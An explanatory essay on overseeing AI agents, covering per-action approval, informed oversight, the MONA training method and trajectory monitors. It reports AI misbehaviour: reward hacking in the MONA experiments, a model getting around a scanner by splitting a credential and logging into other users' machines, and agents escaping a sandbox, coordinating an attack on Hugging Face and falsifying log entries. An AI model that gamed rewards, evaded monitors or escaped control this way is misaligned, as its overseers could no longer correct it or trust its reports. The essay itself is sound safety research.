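Some legal scholars would avoid asking what an algorithm really intends. A footnote in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports Ayres and Balkin's view that courts can ascribe intentions to AI agents and hold them to objective standards, even if the agents have no intentions. According to *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025), ignoring intent altogether would make some laws unenforceable against algorithms, because for some offences the actor's intent is what makes the act wrong.

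### Whether current models have stable intentions

Some researchers doubt that language models have intentions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that they actually have the intentionality people attribute to them. *Lessons from a Chimp* criticizes studies of AI "scheming" for often describing models as having beliefs and goals when the findings don't justify it. The counterfactual definitions avoid part of this criticism, since *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes Ward and colleagues' test as "behavioral rather than mentalistic". An engineer can test whether an agent still tries to get the server after the backup is in place without deciding whether the agent has a mind.

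The reply works only if the agent is consistent enough that there is a definite answer about what it would have done. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes *goal drift*, in which a temporary subgoal, such as gathering evidence, replaces the task it was meant to serve. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents in a simulation where they had to maximise a hedge fund's profits. Recent agents kept to the goal well under pressure, but they often drifted when their context contained the work of weaker agents that had already drifted. An engineer's finding about an agent's purpose may therefore no longer hold after the agent reads something new.

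An agent can also report an intention that it did not have earlier. Shkolnikov considers a user who asks a model to pick a secret number and reply only "DONE". When the user later asks for the number, the model may say 7, but rerunning it from the same state can produce a different number. The model therefore may not have picked a number before the user asked for it. Similarly, if someone asks the agent a week later why it rented the server, it could come up with a reason on the spot.

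Intent is also harder to infer from behaviour when an agent does not reliably choose the best action. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test agrees with the definition based on the agent's own beliefs and utilities if the agent chooses the best policy under every change of conditions and changes policy only when it gains by doing so. Real models do not meet these conditions. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. So if the data agent still asks for a server after learning that the backup exists, it may be following plan B, or it may want only the backup and have failed to act on what it learned. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that choosing the simpler explanation does not solve this problem.

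Ward and colleagues met this difficulty when testing GPT-4. It translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. But GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was for until the user named the explosive, or the added sentence may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) attributes such difficulties to how easily a language model's beliefs change with context. An experimenter who tries to change one fact may also change the agent's beliefs or goals.

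Ward and colleagues respond that the test is more appropriate the more accurately a system can be described as a rational agent, and they argue that GPT-4 comes close enough for the test to be useful. But they admit it is unclear how far their assumptions hold for language models. Investigators can reduce this uncertainty by varying the conditions more carefully. In Shkolnikov's experiments on two families of open models, some deceptive-looking answers arose without any mechanism aimed at deceiving. In other trials, changing what the recipient knew altered the model's preference for a misleading answer, which is much better evidence of a purpose than the misleading answer alone.

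Shkolnikov adds that even such a result would not show that the model came up with the deceptive aim itself, because the aim may have come from its training or prompt. The aim's origin matters to researchers describing what models are like, but much less to the engineer, because an agent that copied plan B from a document would use the server the same way as one that devised the plan.

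## When approving each action separately is enough

A request for a server is hard to judge because the agent may have a plan that the request does not show. An agent whose only aim was to take the actions its overseer would endorse would have no hidden plan, so judging its actions one at a time would lose little. The best argument for per-action approval is that developers might be able to build such an agent.

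### Agents that choose what their overseer would approve

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a design of this kind in 2014. Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, describes the procedure in *Approval directed agents*. At each step, the agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls this *approval-directed* behaviour, in contrast to goal-directed behaviour, in which an agent picks actions for their expected results. His wider term *act-based* covers agents that people judge by their individual acts rather than by a long-term goal.

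If the company's data agent worked this way, it would rent a server only when it expected the engineer, after long thought, to rate renting above every alternative. A server could also help the agent escape, but that would not raise the rating unless the engineer wanted it to escape. The argument that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gather resources is therefore much weaker here, because a resource's usefulness counts only as far as the engineer would endorse that use.

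The agent follows the same procedure for whatever it does with the server afterwards. It would copy itself there only if it expected a high rating for doing so, and it would presumably expect a very low one. Approval direction therefore also protects against a change of purpose, because the agent considers the expected rating again each time it uses what it has. It protects less well against accumulated harm. If the engineer would rate each of 100 access keys highly when considering it alone, the agent would create all 100.

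The engineer doesn't have to rate anything in practice, because the agent acts on a prediction of the rating. The imagined review can therefore be far more careful than a real one. In one version, the agent predicts what the overseer would answer if they understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. The imagined overseer can also have assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight. A user who clicks "allow" on a command they have not read gives it no such review, so the theoretical case for approval-directed agents does not carry over to current approval prompts.

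Christiano also expects mistakes to do less damage in this design. If an apathetic overseer rated actions superficially, the agent would do mediocre work and someone would soon notice, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the error. The drawback is that the agent takes only actions that look good to both it and its overseer, so the less capable of the two limits the quality of its decisions. For example, an approval-directed chess player makes the moves its overseer would think are good, which may not be the best ones.

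How the overseer rates actions matters too. Christiano imagines an agent that sees a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse and believes its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. Ratings that reflect the stakes can correct this. If a safe crossing is rated 1, a detour 0.995 and a collapse 0, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent takes the detour. A two-button approval prompt resembles the first scheme because the engineer cannot use it to express how bad a mistake would be.

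### The informed oversight problem

All this assumes that the overseer's considered rating would be accurate. It might not be, even if the overseer is more capable than the agent. Christiano called this the *informed oversight problem*, and Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a formal version. An agent A produces an output *y*, and an overseer B pays it a reward B(*y*). The output's true value to the overseer is U(*y*). The agent maximizes the reward it expects, and this amounts to maximizing the true value only if B(*y*) estimates U(*y*) as well as the agent itself could. Put another way, the agent must not be able to predict the overseer's errors:

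$$\mathbb{E}_A[U(y) - B(y)] = 0 \quad \text{for every output } y$$

Here 𝔼 with subscript A is the average given everything the agent knows. If the condition holds, the agent cannot gain by looking for outputs that the overseer overrates, because it cannot tell which ones they are. If the condition fails, the agent's best strategy may be to find those outputs.

Christiano's best-known example is plagiarism. An overseer asks an agent for an original critical essay and gives it a library so large that the overseer can check only a small part of it. Even if the overseer is a better critic and writer than the agent, they may be unable to tell whether the essay is original, because only the agent knows which book it copied.

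In some cases the agent could supply the fact the overseer is missing. Arbital describes an agent that solves a Sudoku puzzle and hands over part of its solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but may find a different solution and be unable to tell whether the agent's part belongs to a valid one. The agent can settle this by showing the rest. A harder example is a picture of a cat that may contain a secret message. Someone can prove that the picture has a message by decoding it, but there is no short proof that it has none.

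The server request is more like the cat pictures. An agent following plan A can show the engineer its backup script, but this doesn't prove the agent will never use the machine for anything else. Arbital discusses letting the overseer see the agent's thought processes, which would give the overseer the information the agent has, but this works only if the overseer can interpret them.

### Refusing actions the overseer does not understand

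In an online exchange with Christiano, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, suggested that the overseer give a low rating to any action it cannot see the reason for. This would limit the agent to the overseer's level, but Dai thought that acceptable if developers could make the overseer more capable later.

Christiano replied that the rule would sacrifice too much usefulness. Some actions reliably work well for reasons that are very hard to discover. An agent under Dai's rule could never take them, so it would fall behind agents without the rule. Strengthening the overseer might not close the gap, because by the time the overseer understood one such action, a more capable agent would have found others that were even harder to understand.

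Dai then proposed that the agent explain each action. Christiano saw two difficulties, besides whether anyone could believe the explanation. The overseer sometimes needs help to see why an action is *bad*, and the agent may have learned complicated regularities from its training data that a hint cannot convey.

It is unclear which actions Dai's rule would exclude because, as Christiano pointed out, any action has some consequences the overseer understands and others it does not. The engineer knows why a data agent might request a server, so a rule against puzzling actions would allow the request.

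Dai next suggested that the overseer ask how much they would approve of the action if they had thought of it themselves. People make mistakes with their own ideas too, so Dai asked why the agent's would be worse. Christiano answered that people who devise a sophisticated plan themselves normally understand why it works. They might come up with one that has a hidden flaw, but only through bad luck, whereas an agent that searches widely for highly rated actions can find such flaws systematically. In his example, an owner rewards an agent whenever the owner's computers appear not to have been attacked. The agent might then disable whatever would have revealed an attack. Similarly, an agent told to acquire resources could falsely convince its owner that it had acquired some.

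How much the loss of usefulness matters depends on the job. Christiano had in mind agents that must compete with the most capable systems anyone can build. A company that uses an agent for backups and invoices could probably refuse every action its engineers don't understand and lose little, since they understand most of what that work requires. The company loses much more under this rule when it wants the agent for knowledge its engineers lack.

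### Heavy penalties for rare detections

In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders looked for a way to deter forbidden actions without refusing everything unfamiliar. The overseer checks for violations with a method that catches them at least occasionally, and it gives each one it catches a penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection.

To take invented figures for the plagiarism case, suppose the library has 10,000 books, the agent copied from one, and the overseer reads ten at random. The chance of catching the agent is then one in 1,000. If an essay that passes earns 1 point and a detected copy loses 2,000, the average reward for copying is

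$$0.999 \times 1 - 0.001 \times 2{,}000 = -1.001$$

Submitting nothing earns 0, so an agent that knows it is copying does better to submit nothing.

The weakness is that an agent usually learns about rewards by receiving them. In the online discussion of *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, a commenter objected that if the chance of detection were below one in a billion, the penalty would never appear in training. The resulting agent would be the same as if there had been no penalty. The commenter's formula for the number of attempts needed to learn an action's average reward is

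$$n \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid a)}{\epsilon^2}$$

where Var(*R* | *a*) is the variance of the reward for that action and ε is the acceptable error. In the library example the variance is about 4,000, so learning the average to within half a point would take about 16,000 copied essays. If the chance of detection were one in a billion and the penalty rose to match, it would take about 16 billion.

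The reply was that a sufficiently intelligent agent could work out the average from a description of the rule without being penalized. The commenter doubted this, because in reinforcement learning an agent's preferences come from the rewards it actually receives. Developers could add artificial examples of detected copying, but the agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of copying in the examples.

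Saunders identifies another problem when the agent is unsure whether it is breaking the rule. An agent that worries about accidentally resembling some unknown book would rather write about an obscure blog post than about Shakespeare, even if the Shakespeare essay would be more valuable. Saunders also expects such an agent to favour actions whose violations, if any, the overseer would be least likely to detect, which would make the method harder to use. A commenter pointed out an opposite incentive. Since rare detections carry the largest penalties, an agent that thought an honest essay would probably look like a rare case of plagiarism might plagiarise as obviously as possible to keep the penalty small. Submitting nothing would still be better for the agent, so the method fails safely in this case.

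An overseer cannot judge intent if its only evidence is the books, because it cannot tell whether an agent copied or happened to write something similar. It would need a record from the agent's memory showing that the agent had used the earlier book.

### Training on approval instead of results

Google DeepMind researchers have tested a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which tries to remove the agent's reason to form a hidden plan. It addresses *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of them enough by itself (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025).

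In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts each action to increase the current reward plus all the later ones. With *r* for reward and *i* for the current step, the quantity to maximize is

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

where γ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. MONA uses only

$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The optimization is *myopic*, or short-sighted, because later rewards don't affect how training adjusts the current action. The agent can still learn to take preparatory steps because the approval is *non-myopic*: the overseer thinks ahead and can approve steps that it foresees will be useful. The agent won't learn steps whose usefulness the overseer can't foresee.

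Suppose the data agent has to make a backup, and an automatic check later scores the backup by reading its logs. The agent can keep the logs on a company machine or on a server where it can edit them. If we use invented numbers and ignore the discount γ, the two methods favour different choices.

| First action | Engineer's approval | Score at the next step | Total under ordinary training | Total under MONA |
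|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the logs on a company machine | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Keep the logs where the agent can edit them | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Ordinary training favours the editable logs because they let the agent fake a perfect score later. MONA favours the company machine, which is safer, even though the engineer only slightly prefers it and has not noticed the scheme.

Farquhar and colleagues state the difference as a theorem about *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive over something if its action can affect that thing and, through it, the reward that training maximizes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has control incentives over every later state and reward. Under MONA, it has them only over the current state, reward and approval. The agent therefore still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action, and training for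 approval may reward such concealment.

The theorem does not guarantee that training will penalize every first step of a scheme. If the engineer scored both storage choices 0.6, MONA would favour neither. An agent that happened to choose the editable logs could then raise its immediate score at the next step by changing them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can set up a hack by accident in this way, though they consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for one. Plans A and B begin with identical requests, so MONA helps there only by giving the agent no extra reason to prefer plan B.

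### The MONA experiments

In each of their three main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave the ordinary agent and the MONA agent the same feedback at each step. The agents differed only in how training used later rewards. The comparison therefore also tests whether reviewing every step is enough when training rewards the final result.

The first experiment trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on 649 short programming problems and evaluated it on 500. For each problem, the model first wrote ten tests. A separate copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The model then wrote the program, and its reward depended mainly on how many of its own tests the program passed. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was already too good at such problems for training to show much improvement.

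After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Each test was correct, so the reviewer had no grounds to object. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more of the reward used in training, but the MONA agents did better on tests the researchers had kept back.

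The second experiment gave the same model invented loan applications. The agent had to summarize each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based only on the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the supposedly correct decision every time, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor read every summary and penalized any reference to nationality.

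The ordinary agents scored above 0.4 while the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. They had learned to convey nationality through tone. In summarizing a Welsh teacher's application, one agent described her finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the same income left "very little disposable income". Changing the nationality greatly reduced the ordinary agents' scores, which confirmed that their decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agents scored about 0.4 with or without the change.

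The two steps of the scheme adapted to each other as training went on. At first, a separate, untrained copy of the model could use the slanted summaries about as well as the agent could. Later, the agent made better use of its own summaries than the copy did.

An accident in one run suggests that the monitor did not teach the agent to hide nationality. The researchers mistakenly reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but it still conveyed nationality through tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The result is good evidence that step-by-step review can miss a scheme, but weak evidence that review causes the concealment.

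The third experiment was a game on a grid, usually four squares by four. The agent was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The agent gained 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 for each move. It could block the camera with one box, which let it get both boxes into the hole and earn points for each. The researchers simulated the overseer's approval by calculating how much each move would help an agent that played as intended.

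In the game, the researchers varied how many steps ahead the training looked. With one step, which is MONA, the agent pushed in a single box. With a longer horizon, it learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with large errors, it performed well at some horizons without blocking the camera. In a version with a neural network, they started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to stop.

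A fourth experiment was inconclusive because no lasting hack emerged for MONA to prevent. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried ways of colluding, including signalling through the size of their opening bids, but settled into normal bidding under both methods.

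The researchers designed these small demonstrations to make hacking possible. The language-model tasks had only two steps, whereas a working agent may take hundreds. Still, the results are strong evidence that having a reviewer check each step does not make a result-driven agent safe, since in both language-model tasks the ordinary agent satisfied the reviewer and cheated anyway.

### The cost of relying on foresight

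MONA gives up strategies that work for reasons the overseer cannot foresee, a drawback Christiano raised against Dai. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in their second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Training on human approval would probably have discouraged that move.

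In theory the loss in performance can be small. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible strategy if the approval is ideal. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do from each point onwards, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert, assuming perfect optimization. This makes MONA more promising than copying experts. But the guarantee only covers performance as measured by the reward the designers wrote down, and the reason to use MONA is that this reward has flaws.

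The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking, so MONA was not yet worth the loss in performance. They expected this to change as agents learned to get around monitoring, for example by compressing malicious code so that a scanner would miss it. OpenAI's long-running model did something similar in 2026 when it split an access credential into fragments, although the incident alone doesn't show that it learned this from training against a scanner.

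In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on outcomes, which an overseer might do to recover the lost performance. A frozen copy of the model made a loan decision from each summary, and the result of that decision determined the approval. The agent learned to slant its summaries again, because approval now depended on the final result and a slanted summary led the frozen copy to the decision that scored well.

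Better forecasts can cause the same problem. If the overseer asked a prediction market how well a summary would do, traders might notice the slant and correctly predict a high score. They would have no reason to mention that the score came from using nationality, so the overseer would approve the summary and unknowingly reward the hack. Farquhar and colleagues think it will often be best for the overseer to predict an action's usefulness without seeing what the agent does next.

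Keeping results out altogether is difficult because people learn from experience. As Christiano told Dai, overseers often believe an action is good because similar actions have turned out well, and they can't do without this kind of reasoning. But if those earlier actions only appeared to turn out well, the overseer will approve the next one for the wrong reason. An engineer who has seen fifty reports of successful backups from rented servers will be more willing to approve another server, even if some of those reports were false.

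### Goals from other parts of training

MONA changes only the incentives that reinforcement learning creates. A language model has already learned from text, and its developers may have trained it to have a particular character. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model with such a character could pursue reward hacks that MONA does not encourage. They also cite Richard Ngo's criticism that a model might learn to optimize for something while it works, whatever the horizon of its training.

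Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, makes a related objection to approval-directed agents, that a system trained to predict approval may generalize into pursuing a goal. Christiano had considered how this could begin. The agent might perform a calculation *because* it improves its prediction of ratings, which is already goal-directed behaviour on a small scale. If that carried over to its other choices, the agent would have a use for more computing power whether or not the engineer approved, and the argument about resources would apply again.

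Christiano's answer was to make the agent's internal decisions approval-directed as well, so that it performs a calculation because the overseer would approve of it. In 2014 he considered the feasibility of this probably the most important open question about the design. He also recognized that if developers search for whichever agent scores best on approval, the agent they find might not aim for approval in new situations. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans don't reliably aim to reproduce. He later became more optimistic that developers could build approval-directed agents through such a search, but still considered the obstacles a research priority.

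The camera experiment is somewhat reassuring, since MONA removed a hack that the agent already had. But that agent could not recognize that it was in training and had no reason to behave differently there. A harder case is a model that picked up plan B from its earlier training and asks for the server in the same words as before. MONA would not have taught it plan B, but the engineer could not tell from the approved request whether the model had plan B.

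### Conditions for relying on separate approval

These difficulties matter little when the harm is visible in the action. If the engineer reads the prompt and understands the action, they can refuse to wipe the customer database without knowing how the agent was trained or what its goals are. Where a task allows it, Dai's rule extends this approach to unfamiliar actions, though it means refusing some good ones.

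When the harm depends on later steps, separate approval is enough only if the overseer can judge an action's consequences about as well as the agent can, and the agent has no aim that it would pursue against the overseer's considered judgement. Removing rewards for later results from reinforcement learning makes such an aim less likely but does not rule it out. Training on whole tasks, as in the ordinary reinforcement learning half of the MONA experiments, makes one more likely, even when a reviewer scores every step.

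The size of each step also matters. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, because MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, an agent could have cheated in one step by writing a program that listed the answers to its tests. Similarly, the software may present a long script for approval as one action, even though it is too long for the engineer to judge. Steps can also be too small to show a total, so an engineer who approves access keys one at a time needs to know how many already exist.

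Finally, the agent's later actions must remain subject to approval. An approval-directed agent is safe with a server because it would consult the engineer's judgement again before copying itself there. An engineer who is less sure of the agent's aims can get some of the same protection by requiring the approval software on every machine the agent rents. If the agent then tried to copy itself, it would produce a new request, and this one would differ between plan A and plan B. Without that software, renting the server may be the last step the engineer reviews.

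## What reviewing the whole sequence adds

The obvious alternative to approving each action separately is to review everything the agent has done so far whenever it proposes a new one. Few people can keep hours of an agent's work in mind, so companies usually give this job to a *monitor*, a program (often another language model) that reviews the agent's behaviour and raises alarms.

### OpenAI's trajectory monitor

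OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions in 2026, after its long-running model got past controls that checked single actions. When the model met a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, where earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. OpenAI concluded that a model working for long enough can learn what an approval system fails to catch.

During the pause in internal access, the company also turned the observed failures into new tests. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, so it trained the model to remember them better. The monitor checks each session as it runs for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. If it pauses a session because of a false alarm, the user can let the work continue.

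OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying "a small set" of internal tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. In one of these, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and began logging into its user's other machines. It also tried and failed to log into other employees' machines, and had no good reason for any of this. In another, it ran a command to stop every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

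This is encouraging, but it is hard to say how much. OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks, the detection rate or the false alarm rate, though it described the first version as deliberately conservative and was still trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions. A replayed model doesn't always attempt the same thing twice, so the replay was not an exact before-and-after comparison. The severity ratings are also debatable. Access to a colleague's machine may be trivial or serious depending on the agent's purpose, and OpenAI reports only that there was no good one. Finally, the model had written openly, in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was getting around the scanner, and a monitor would have more difficulty with a model that did not disclose this.

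OpenAI has since expanded the system (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026). Probes look for patterns in the model's internal activity, reviewer models read its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript and decide whether a person should intervene. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), monitoring covered all internal deployments that use tools.

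OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying recorded activity from a serious incident. In July 2026, agents that the company was evaluating on hacking tasks escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, which would have left ample time to stop them. But the escape was itself a violation, so the replay shows that the system can catch an attack in progress, which is easier than recognising one while every step still looks permissible. OpenAI also knew about the incident when it designed the system.

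### Safe steps that add up to a violation

In Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, the example is an agent that has to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. It searches the customer records, reads some emails, saves what it needs to a file and sends a message through an outside email service. The message contains raw customer data. Dhodapkar and Pishori call this *safety drift*: each action *a* is safe given its immediate context, but the whole sequence breaks a safety rule. In symbols, the sequence is unsafe even though

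$$\text{safe}(a_t \mid \text{context}_t) = \text{true} \quad \text{for every step } t$$

The definition doesn't mention intent, so it covers the harm that builds up when nobody wants it.

Their monitor keeps a running record of the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. The first two can only rise, since an agent can't undo having read a password, for example. Twelve rules convert the record into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For instance, reading sensitive data and then doing something irreversible over the network counts as a violation.

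To learn how agents move between levels, Dhodapkar and Pishori ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks, which gave 357 runs. They used 285 of these to estimate a *Markov chain*, a model in which the chance of each next level depends only on the current one. If **P** is the table of these chances, the probability of a violation within *h* steps from level *i* is

$$\left[\mathbf{P}^h\right]_{i,\,\text{violated}}$$

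At the mild level, an agent has a 13% chance of a violation on the next step, a 74% chance of staying at mild and a 13% chance of moving to elevated, where the chance of a violation is 7% per step. The probability of a violation within two steps is therefore

$$0.13 + 0.74 \times 0.13 + 0.13 \times 0.07 \approx 0.24$$

Within five steps, the probability of a violation reaches 46%. The monitor uses a separate table for each type of task and intervenes when the probability passes a threshold. Because the levels never fall and always have some chance of rising, the model implies that every agent eventually commits a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori warn against giving this result much weight, because real agents finish their tasks and stop.

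They compared the monitor with a language model that judged each action, on 72 runs they had kept back.

| Method | Violating runs caught | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judging each action alone | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language model that also sees the last three actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Markov-chain monitor | 94.7% | 11.8% |

On average, the monitor gave 3.7 steps of warning, but most of its success may come from identifying the type of task. All 100 runs of research and communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, compared with 6 of the 157 runs of technical tasks. Across all 357 runs, a monitor that ignored the agent's actions and flagged every task of the first two types at the start would have caught 96.8% of the violations and wrongly flagged 11.7% of the safe runs, which is about as good as the actual monitor's results.

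Another problem is that Dhodapkar and Pishori's rules label violations by which tool the agent used, not by what it wrote. If an agent read sensitive records and then emailed a properly cleaned summary, the rules would still count a violation, and a judge that correctly passed the email would be marked wrong. The researchers acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate. The same rules would be of little use in the invoice case, where the auditor was supposed to receive an email and the harm depended on whether it contained totals or raw rows.

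A running record works better when the danger comes from a total, as with the 100 access keys, because a monitor can count keys without knowing why the agent wanted them.

### Predicting where a sequence leads

Dhodapkar and Pishori had to decide in advance which combinations of actions were dangerous. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether people and models can tell, without such rules, that a series of defensible steps will lead to something wrong. Its 1,000 trajectories cover academia, law and contracts, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. They come in pairs that share a situation and task, but one trajectory in each pair also serves a hidden aim. In an example about university admissions, the steps include publishing the criteria, changing how much each one counts and discussing which applicants would suit which staff. These steps are all normal procedure, but they could also prepare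 the way for choosing applicants with ties to particular staff.

The researchers cut each harmful trajectory just before the first openly wrong act, then asked whether the steps before the cut would lead to one. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and has a maximum of 1. Flagging everything scores 0.667 because half the cases are harmful.

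| | F1 | Harmful cases missed | Correct alarms if 8% of cases are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.907 | – | – |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 13.9% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 30.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B, answering directly | 0.796 | 26.8% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning first | 0.588 | 52.3% | 87.8% |

GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed three in ten harmful cases. Gemma3-27B missed fewer, but about two-thirds of its alarms would be false if 8% of cases were harmful. The researchers had no figure for agents, so they took the 8% from estimates of how many user requests are malicious. If the share were 1%, the engineer's starting estimate in the earlier example, only about 6% of Gemma's alarms would be correct. No model in this comparison met even the researchers' lenient standard of missing at most a quarter of harmful cases with at least 70% of alarms correct. Specialised safety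 models did far worse still, with a best score of 0.261, apparently because their training had covered only explicit harm.

Letting the Qwen models reason before answering usually lowered their scores. When the researchers had another model classify the reasoning errors, two kinds were most common. The Qwen models trusted formal procedures too readily, and they assessed each step in isolation without considering what the steps added up to. A monitor given the whole sequence can therefore still approve the log one line at a time, much as the engineer did.

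People's high score suggests that the task is feasible, but the evidence is limited. Pairs of annotators agreed only moderately, and the researchers removed anyone who scored below 0.3. The trajectories were also invented by a language model and had only five to ten steps. An engineer reading a night's worth of commands has a much harder job.

A monitor also has to decide when to interrupt. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) marks two points in each of 1,139 simulated trajectories: the first sign of risk, and the step after which the harm would be irreversible. In one trajectory, the first sign is a notice that some files are critical assets, and the irreversible step is the agent's command to delete them without confirmation. The monitor read the history up to each step and decided whether to interrupt. GPT-4o did best of the 16 models tested, most of which are no longer current,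 but it stopped the agent between the two points and identified the right type of risk in only 40.7% of cases. On average, the models intervened before there was any sign of risk in 46.6% of cases, and too late in fewer than 1%.

Alarming words seem to have triggered many of those early interruptions. When Sun and colleagues replaced these words with neutral ones, the open models lost most of their ability to intervene in time, while the strongest proprietary models lost less of it. Like approval prompts, an oversensitive monitor interrupts the user often, mostly over harmless work.

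### Reading a monitor's internal states

A safety model's internal activity may contain evidence that a monitor needs but that is missing from the model's answer. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) studied this with pairs of trajectories that had identical messages and final actions. Only the description of the tool that the agent called differed, which made the call safe in one trajectory and unsafe in the other. When asked for a verdict, three safety models did no better than chance at ranking the unsafe trajectory as more dangerous. Rankings based on the models' internal activity were correct for up to 94% of the pairs.

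They then built a monitor on this finding. It passes the whole trajectory through an ordinary language model and, without having the model write an answer, feeds the numbers that represent the text at an intermediate layer to a small classifier trained on labelled examples. On six collections of agent trajectories, the best version averaged 86.2 out of 100 (F1 again, averaged over the safe and unsafe classes), compared with 62.3 for the best existing open safety model. Much of the lead depended on having trained on similar examples. When Jiao and Anderson left each collection out of training and tested on it, the averages were 65.7 and 61.1. A company whose agent does unfamiliar work can expect a lead closer to this smaller one.

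The method uses the internal states of the monitor, not those of the agent under review, and the monitor processes the same log that a person could read. Jiao and Anderson scored only completed trajectories, so their results don't show how early the monitor would detect a problem.

### Incomplete logs

All these methods assume that the log records what the agent did and why. When many agents share the work, part of the explanation may be in another agent's log. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports that in the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a shared board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sampled 30 agents and found that 9 had taken on work that traced back to a single coordinating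 agent. A reviewer with only one of those 9 logs would have seen an assignment but not the planning behind it.

Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and in about 7% of them the agents had falsified some entries, apparently only as small tests. Because the transcripts often ran to millions of tokens, METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it considered unreliable. These reviewers often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing, and one described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. A monitor that reads a long session may make the same error, because much of what it reads is the agent's own account of its work.

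### When both plans have the same log

Even a complete and accurate log records only what has already happened. In the example of the backup and the escaping copy, the agent has done a day of ordinary data analysis and now asks for a server. Suppose its visible record is the same under plan A and plan B. A monitor given that record will flag both plans equally often, so if it catches 80% of the agents with plan B, it also stops 80% of those with plan A. The likelihood ratio for the entire log is one, as it was for the single request, so the engineer's estimate doesn't change.

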